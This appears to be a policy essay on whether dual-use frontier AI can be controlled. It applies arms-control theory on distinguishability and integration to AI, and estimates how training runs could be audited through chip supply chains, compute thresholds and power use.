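# Dual-Use AI: Controlling Development Without Driving It Into Secrecy

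## Dual use, and what it means to control AI development

In the narrow sense used in export-control law, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, applies the term to items, including software and technology, that can serve both purposes. A machine tool that cuts parts for cars and missiles is a typical example.

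In a broader sense, the term covers any technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Later writers extended it to anything with a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary one. The two senses differ because military use isn't always harmful. An army can use AI to run its field hospitals without harming anyone, while a swindler can use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails that have nothing to do with the military. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied both senses to AI. They reasoned that AI is dual-use in the way that human intelligence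 is, because some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not.

Governments have not agreed on one meaning of "dual-use." *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found in 2024 that no multilateral agreement classed advanced AI as dual-use. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied the term to large AI models because they might help people build biological weapons or break into software. The EU's AI Act does not describe models that way, though it covers some of the same risks.

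"General-purpose" describes how many things a technology can do, while "dual-use" describes the ends people can put it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Betaflight, a free program that controls small drones in flight, is dual-use without being general-purpose. It does one job, and Ukrainian manufacturers now use it in kamikaze drones, as Righetti and Boulanin report. The most capable AI models are both, which makes them awkward for export-control officials, who work from lists of specific items and uses. Nobody can write such a list for a model whose full abilities even its testers struggle to establish, a difficulty CFG raises.

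AI also differs from older dual-use technologies in how it combines wide use with destructive power. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares it with railroads, which spread everywhere but had no destructive power, and nuclear technology, which has that power but has stayed largely under government control. Much of the argument about control depends on how widely a technology is used (its integration) and how easily an inspector can tell its restricted uses from its permitted ones (its distinguishability).

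### One model, two users

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues gave software that searches other software for flaws as one example of dual use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

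Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. The model has no separate attack component that a regulator could order the company to remove.

In rough outline, someone gives the model a program, and the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and writes an exploit, a piece of code that proves the flaw is real by using it. A defender then sends the result to the program's maintainers, who fix the flaw, while an attacker runs the exploit against somebody who has not installed the fix. Until that last step, someone watching the computer would see much the same operations in both cases.

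Anthropic responded by limiting access to the model to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In October 2026, it moved to three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional ones. This is good evidence that the restricted release helped the firms included in it, but it cannot show how an open release would have gone. Mosk also points out that the restriction left firms in different countries unequally protected.

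Limiting one model does not confine the ability either. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw, in six hours, in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto reported the flaw, but someone with bad intentions could have used the same method.

### How a frontier model is made and run

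Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include models up to one year behind the state of the art.

Making such a model starts with specialized chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The developer, or a cloud company that rents computing power to it, installs tens of thousands of them in a data center, where fast networking lets them work as one machine. The chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The computing power they supply is called compute.

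Developers then choose the model's design and assemble its training data, a huge collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

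In post-training, the next phase, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. This phase has typically needed much less compute than pre-training (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). But the Safety Report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so outsiders can infer less about a model's capabilities from the size of its pre-training run than they used to.

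Training produces a set of weights, in effect a very large file. The file is easy to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The company can keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), sell access while the weights stay on servers it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and safeguards become easier to remove.

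Inference means running a finished model, as happens each time someone asks it a question. Serving millions of customers takes large data centers, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference already used most AI compute in 2024. But running a single copy takes relatively little compute, so small deployments are hard to find.

An outsider could look or step in at any of these points, though not equally well.

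| Step | What an outsider could examine | How an outsider could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and shipping records | License or refuse a sale |
| Data center | Location, number of chips, power use | Require registration; send inspectors |
| Training run | Compute used, code, data, logs | Require notice or tests; limit or stop the run |
| Weights | The model's abilities; the security of the servers that hold it | Require tests and protection against theft |
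| Release | Test results, terms of access | Delay release; limit it to vetted users |
| Everyday running | Usage records, incidents | Cut off a user; punish a harmful use |

Two units measure the hardware and the work it does. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP gives the size of a training run, much as kilowatt-hours give the amount of electricity a household has consumed. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, so a newer chip with twice the power counts as two. It describes capacity, as kilowatts do. Simple multiplication connects them:

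training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of full speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Running 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed gives 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It also puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At the same efficiency, those 16 chips would need about 1,500 years to finish the larger run. Compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a rule applies, are based on this kind of arithmetic.

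### Audit and verification

An audit is an outside examination of a developer, facility or model to check whether a claim is true or a rule is being followed. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier audits that require deep and secure access to non-public information, which could include a model's internals, records of how the company divides its compute among projects, and interviews with staff.

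Verification covers all the ways one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and may include audits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists security features inside chips, devices that monitor chips from outside, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.

An inspector has to confirm that the declared uses of compute, the ones a party has itself reported, are what the party says they are and comply with the rules. The inspector also has to establish that there are no undeclared uses. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size. Inside a declared facility, a data center that its owner has reported to the inspecting authority, an inspector can compare the logs with the number of chips and the power they drew. But even a perfect audit of every declared facility would not rule out a second building that nobody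 has reported, so checking for one takes other methods.

### Rules on development and rules on use

A rule on development applies to the people making a model, before there is a finished product to misuse. It might require them to report a large training run or test the model during training, or it might prohibit the run. A rule on use applies to people who already have the model or access to it. Examples include laws against hacking and a duty to check customers' identities.

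In most industries regulators concentrate on products and their use. Sastry and colleagues say the usual methods are barring the sale of products that fail to meet a specification and holding manufacturers liable for harm. Project Glasswing also controls use, though a company imposed it rather than a state. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview and was deciding who could run it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead control development. It would prohibit training above a set scale, along with some research, but let people keep using the AI they already had.

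The line between development and use is not always clear. Publishing a model's weights comes after most of the development, but it changes who can enforce any later rule on use, because the company no longer controls the copies. A company that has a new model work on designing its successor is using one model to develop another, and an authority that regulated only sales to the public would miss this.

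### Confidential and covert

AI companies ordinarily keep their training code and unreleased results confidential, since competitors would like to have both. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details bearing on safety and security are legitimately confidential. This is part of their case for auditors who can read the details and publish only the conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar allowance for trade secrets, but warns that outsiders know little about the models companies run internally.

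Covert development is development that someone deliberately hides from an authority entitled to know of it. Sastry and colleagues recount that before the American executive order of 2023, only the companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, and the US government typically heard of a new model when the public did. Those runs were confidential but not covert, because the government was not yet entitled to know of them. Once a law requires a company to report such a run, a company that conceals it is developing covertly, even if it does exactly what it did before.

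Withholding the same information can be lawful in one country and a violation in another. A developer that openly moves to a country with weaker rules has not hidden anything. A government's classified AI project may be lawful at home, and it becomes covert toward other states only if an agreement entitles them to know about it. A company can also keep its work confidential while disclosing it fully to the authorities, by showing it only to an inspector bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

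### Two claims about control

One claim is that dual use makes AI development possible to audit but also creates drawbacks to auditing it. Frontier development uses commercial chips that inspectors can count and data centers they can visit. But those data centers also hold trade secrets and serve customers who have nothing to do with weapons, so inspections expose confidential information and restrictions affect lawful users.

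The other claim is that strict control may push development into hiding or into places with weaker rules, where it is harder to govern. Sastry and colleagues, who see promise in governing AI through compute, list incentives for evasion among the risks. The claim holds only if a strict rule would leave a larger amount of dangerous development unseen than a milder one would. Showing that some developers would evade a strict rule is not enough, since people evade mild rules too.

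## Two properties that decide whether a dual-use technology can be controlled

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals who kept an agreement to limit a weapon could save part of that money without either losing ground, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat, but in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They try to explain why states so often refuse.

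Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also see how to attack the base. A side that inspects more closely can be surer that the other is complying, but it also learns more that would help it in a war. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

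In one model, state B might arm in secret while state A watches for it. In each period, B's program succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, A's monitoring detects it with probability τ. If it does succeed, A also finds out, because B has a strong incentive to reveal the new weapon and bargain with it. A therefore finds out with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10 percent and τ is 50 percent, this probability is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 percent.

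Leaving out the discount that the full model applies to future gains, B keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting, which is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

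The lowest τ that satisfies this condition is the least monitoring that A can accept. This minimum rises with the importance of the weapon. A total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred weapons, because cheating on a total ban would change the balance of power more.

But B can't accept unlimited monitoring either. As τ rises, A learns more about B's weaknesses, and past some point A would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to honor the deal. B foresees this and refuses that much monitoring. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring A can accept is no more than the most B can tolerate. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always be enough in this model, however tempting the weapon.

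Iraq in the 1990s shows how severe the trade-off can be. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see inside them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also handled his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspections at these places, which senior American officials took as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

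Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles by inspecting any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept this. In the next round of talks, they asked for access to only one production facility. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the facility was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the arrangement good enough and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

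### What makes the trade-off severe

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the severity of the trade-off to the technology's distinguishability and integration.

The study defines distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the equipment's physical features, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert the civilian version into a weapon. A warship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has heavy armor and large guns, but a microbe grown for a vaccine may look just like one grown for a weapon. Where distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see more before they can tell whether a state is cheating.

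Integration is measured by a technology's cost and its range of military and civilian uses, so cheap technologies with many uses count as highly integrated. Inspections do more damage when integration is high, because inspectors learn about things the agreement doesn't cover. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors would see how many drones of any kind the other country could build in a war, which would help them choose targets. They might also learn the design of an advanced power system and pass it to a competing company at home.

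A technology can be powerful without being highly integrated. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country, but they score low on integration because they have few uses and are mostly separate from everything else.

Combining the two properties gives four predictions.

| | Narrow use (low integration) | Wide use (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects: few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
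| Military use hard to tell apart | Agreement possible if states accept intrusive inspection of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear power | Worst prospects, a "dead zone": inspectors need to see too much and would learn too much. Example: anti-satellite weapons |

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, which they date from about 1760. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to avoid missing any technology that states had managed to limit. This gave 24 technologies. They split those that changed over time into separate periods, which brought the total to 29 episodes. They wrote a case study of each episode, scored both properties as high or low, and examined what happened when states tried to negotiate.

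Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

### Missiles, satellites and reactors

In 1964, the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. At the time, the rockets that launched satellites were much the same as those that carried warheads. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet military and space programs shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore also wanted to station inspectors at civilian space facilities, receive notice of every launch, and examine each rocket before it launched, but the Soviet Union refused.

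By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had become so different that American analysts could easily tell them apart. Space rockets had become larger, still used liquid fuel, and stood on open launch pads for days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened silos and increasingly used solid fuel. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits.

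Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to satellite surveillance, which improved until each side could count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites could already see the launch sites in 1962, but analysts struggled to tell what the rockets were for. They have a point, but silos only help an observer who can see them, and Vaynman and Volpe also report that the differences became easier to observe as satellites improved. Silos and better satellites came in the same few years, so we can't tell from one failure and one success how much each contributed.

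Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control. Early satellites did few things, and analysts could often work out a Soviet satellite's purpose from its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to catch a violation. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to maneuver and dock with each other, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Meanwhile, armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors began to use them too.

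The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and in 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle distinguish weapons from other spacecraft, but would create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing sensitive information.

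Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since a government that wants to keep a weapon can always blame verification. The timing is more persuasive. The superpowers signed the second SALT agreement, on missiles, in June 1979, six months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Bad relations can't be the whole explanation, since the same two governments could still agree on the technology whose military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart.

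Civilian and military nuclear programs are as hard to tell apart as civilian and military spacecraft. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a country that builds a civilian nuclear industry does much of the work of a weapons program. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program."

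States nevertheless agreed to inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them produce nuclear material if the International Atomic Energy Agency can check what they do with it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute states' willingness to be inspected to low integration. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. When West German officials objected in 1967 that the Soviet Union might send inspectors to spy, they worried about nuclear trade secrets and did not mention wider military ones. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

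Inspection has limits even here. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear program, the agency gained wider powers in 1997, but it could not make spot checks of conventional military sites. The 2015 agreement with Iran opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring, but Coe and Vaynman note that it left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives that a bomb needs. Access to those bases would have shown the United States useful targets.

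### How strong the evidence is

The scores are judgments, and informed people can disagree about them. Under the codebook for Vaynman and Volpe's study, researchers decide which attributes matter most for a given technology and then choose high or low, with no numerical rule for combining the attributes. Vaynman and Volpe class aircraft among the technologies whose military versions are easy to recognize. Yet Vaynman, in a paper with Coe, found that British and American officials in the 1920s and 1930s thought air forces almost impossible to limit because factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

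The cases are also few and unevenly spread. Sixteen of the 29 episodes concern widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, while the prediction about where control has the best prospects rests on just two, missiles since 1970 and early spacecraft. Both come mainly from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Some of the predictions are hard to refute. For a technology that is narrow but hard to distinguish, the theory predicts "modest" prospects and a severe need for inspection. The authors count both the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states accepted inspection, and the failed missile freeze of 1964, where they refused it, as strong support. Inspection was the point of dispute in both cases, as predicted, but the theory would have been little help in forecasting whether there would be a treaty. The freeze also fits the theory less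 well in another respect. American officials privately worried that inspections would reveal the design of their warheads, whereas the theory implies only a mild disclosure problem for a technology with so few uses.

Vaynman and Volpe ask what effect technology has if everything else is equal, and accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), is about one of those other causes. Changes of leadership and social unrest can create uncertainty that makes agreement between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of the book. States may therefore fail to reach a deal even when a technology scores well on both properties, though verification is unlikely to be the obstacle.

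### Where AI belongs

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their conclusion and expect attempts at international control to fail. They reason that a military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. But AI will also be part of many weapons and commercial products, and a state that let a rival study one system would fear revealing how similar systems work. For technologies like this, they suggest that states limit behavior instead of capability.

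Their supplementary material quickly scores some technologies that they left out of the study because they are not weapons in themselves. It rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put the hardware behind AI in the dead zone too. The authors don't treat this as evidence for their theory. States have seldom had much reason to limit such general tools, so the lack of treaties about them proves little.

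All of this concerns the line between military and civilian AI, but a rule need not follow that line. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that building it with current methods would require the very largest data centers and recognizable AI chips, so other states could tell such a project from most civilian work by physical traces such as data center construction. They also argue that superintelligence can't be integrated into an economy before it exists.

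Their argument about distinguishability is sound only in part, because an outsider can recognize a project's size but not its purpose. A company might use the same building and chips to train its next commercial model. A ban on superintelligence projects would therefore have to cover all training above some size, whatever its purpose, and this breadth would make it easy to check. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option that the great powers had between the world wars. They could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from having to tell trucks from military transport but deprived the civilian economy of motor vehicles. A limit on large training runs is far narrower, but it would also give up some civilian uses to make inspection easier.

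The claim about integration is weaker. Superintelligence may not exist yet, but inspectors would be visiting an existing data center. If it also runs models for an army or a bank, they may learn about those models. Katzke and Futerman propose keeping training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, which would help in the same way that the redesigned inspections helped the missile treaty. How integrated a training site is therefore depends partly on how its owner chooses to lay it out.

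How reliable verification must be depends on what each side could gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of democracy at home, so each state would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. Assuming the state that races gets the 2, a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even rather poor verification would be enough.

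This conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at any value of p, and only checks that could catch cheating in time would preserve the agreement. A government that believes it could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals would choose payoffs closer to these. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their case for distinguishability would weaken if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made much smaller runs sufficient.

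### Four things a rule might limit

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), a researcher at OpenAI, asks at which stage an observer could best tell civilian from military AI. The paper concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey considers these models highly integrated and rates their distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for the software of a finished system, and high for military hardware. Together with the argument about large training runs, these ratings suggest roughly the following placement.

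| What a rule would limit | Distinguishability | Integration | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set size | High, while such runs need very large data centers | Lower at a dedicated site, high at a shared one | Long-range missiles since 1970, or warships if the site is shared |
| A small model fine-tuned for military work | Low | High | Anti-satellite weapons |
| A copy of a model's weights | Very low | High | Anti-satellite weapons |
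| A weapon that uses AI | High for most hardware, medium at best for software | High | Warships for the hardware, anti-satellite weapons for the software |

Fine-tuning is post-training aimed at a particular kind of task. A military could take a model that already recognizes objects in pictures and fine-tune it on satellite images to spot a rival's missiles. This takes little compute compared with pre-training, so an outside observer would have little to notice. An inspector could learn a good deal from the fine-tuning data, which Hickey considers more revealing than the pre-training data. Only the fine-tuning data would settle whether the model is for military use, but in this example it consists of secret reconnaissance images, which the state would be especially unwilling to show.

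Weights are harder still to control, because someone can copy or steal the file with little risk of detection. Nothing in the file marks it as civilian or military, since a model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports. To establish that a country held no forbidden copy, inspectors would have to search every government and private computer able to store one. A rule could still require known developers to guard the weights on their servers, where the weights start out.

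A weapon's hardware gives observers some evidence of what it can do. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis because it posed little threat to Russia's own missiles. A more general AI model might learn to predict a long-range missile's path, but the interceptor still couldn't reach the missile.

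Hickey therefore recommends that states limit the weapons AI can control, and suggests three other measures. States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that copy themselves. They could share test results, perhaps under a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. They could also use AI to search satellite images and sensor data for violations.

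The measures differ in what they can achieve. Sharing tests of a model already on the market reveals few secrets, but it also reveals little about a military version that the other side keeps to itself. Better analysis of satellite images makes large objects easier to find but doesn't help find a file on a disk. Limits on weapons are the easiest to check, but only for hardware. An inspector can count launchers but will struggle to confirm which model runs on them, because the operator can change the software after the inspector leaves. Even some hardware is hard to check. Drones are among the weapons most likely to carry AI, and Vaynman and Volpe had already put them in the dead zone because many military drones look just like civilian ones.

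## Why large-scale AI development can be audited

Companies buy the chips, buildings and electricity for frontier AI openly, and this leaves business records whether or not anyone regulates AI. They report their spending to shareholders, apply for building permits, sign contracts with power utilities and declare shipments to customs. Many developers also rent chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records of the computing power they supply. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own only a small part of the computing power they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI.

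An auditor can compare the records that different parties keep of the same transaction. Juniewicz did this with customs data for 2024–25 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap. If it does, the smugglers kept the servers out of Malaysia's records but failed to keep them out of China's.

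### A supply chain with few makers

The most advanced chips come from very few companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for the logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

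The buyers at this stage are just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of this packaging capacity and of the high-bandwidth memory supply, by value, in 2025. An inspector who watched the packaging lines and the memory makers' deliveries would therefore see most of the world's AI chips being made and few other products.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could realistically evade this system with a secret frontier-chip factory in the next few years, because the factory would have to be too large and complex.

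China is harder to audit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. An agreement that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss the chips China makes for itself, and inspectors could count those only if the Chinese government let them in.

Tracking new chips also misses the millions already sold, but the stock is growing so fast that older chips will soon make up a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, a registry that recorded every new chip from today would cover 60 percent of the world's AI compute after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84 percent after two (1 − 1/2.5²), even if it included no older chips. There would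 still be enough older chips for many large training runs, though.

### Who owns the existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers that Epoch did not break down by company, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

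Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. The ownership data stop there, and total AI compute has grown a great deal since.

Epoch AI (2026) estimated who bought the 15.7 million chips by starting from the sellers' revenue and dividing it among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nobody physically tracked the chips, and the estimates have wide margins. Google's own chips, for example, came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. In April 2026, Epoch also corrected an error that had inflated the unattributed group, and therefore the world total, by around a million.

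An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had identified the buildings that held only 15 percent of the total. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that by July 2026, Epoch listed more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, which accounted for about 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. A government that could order owners to declare their data centers would start with much more information.

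### A training run of 10^27 FLOP

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. At 989 trillion operations per second and 40 percent of full speed, the arithmetic for H100s is:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds ≈ 80,000 chip-years

80,000 × 365 ÷ 100 ≈ 290,000 chips for 100 days

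Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's disclosure of its electric power. The run would occupy about a sixth of that capacity for more than three months.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which gives 290 megawatts for this run. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so by this rule the run would need about 410 megawatts.

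The training run would draw as much power as ten to fourteen towns of 50,000 people, if their residents used electricity at the same rate as New Yorkers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) equates 10 gigawatts with roughly twice New York City's consumption. The city therefore uses about 5 gigawatts for 8.5 million people, or 590 watts each, and a town of 50,000 would use about 30 megawatts. New Yorkers use less electricity than most Americans, so the number of towns would be smaller elsewhere in the United States.

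Smaller training runs leave proportionally smaller physical traces. Another proposal in the comparison would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set it at 10^24.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | People who would use as much, at New York's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290–410 MW | 490,000–700,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | 4,900–7,000 |
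| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | 490–700 |

Newer hardware reduces the number of chips needed for the largest run. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so about 126,000 would be enough. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, but 8,000 H100s would need ten years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

### Completeness and correctness

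The million H100-equivalents in Epoch's correction would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP. Public records can therefore show which companies are capable of frontier training, but not that nobody else is doing it.

An authority that wanted to show this would need completeness, meaning it knows about all the chips that matter, and correctness, meaning the chips it knows about are being used as their owners declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three problems: keeping new chips out of unmonitored places, finding hidden older chips, and preventing violations at monitored sites. The first two serve completeness, and the third serves correctness.

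The eight proposals focus mainly on monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as a violation takes less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first, because a small site looks much like any other building. Inspectors can check each chip at a monitored site however small the forbidden run, though the cost rises as more sites come under the rule.

### Checking that declared chips do what their owner says

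An audit of a declared data center would begin with an inventory. Inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers against the manufacturer's delivery records, and return later to make sure that none had been removed. This requires organization but no new science. Between visits, inspectors might use location verification, a group of methods for establishing where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that American policymakers increasingly favor these methods for catching smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that calls for them.

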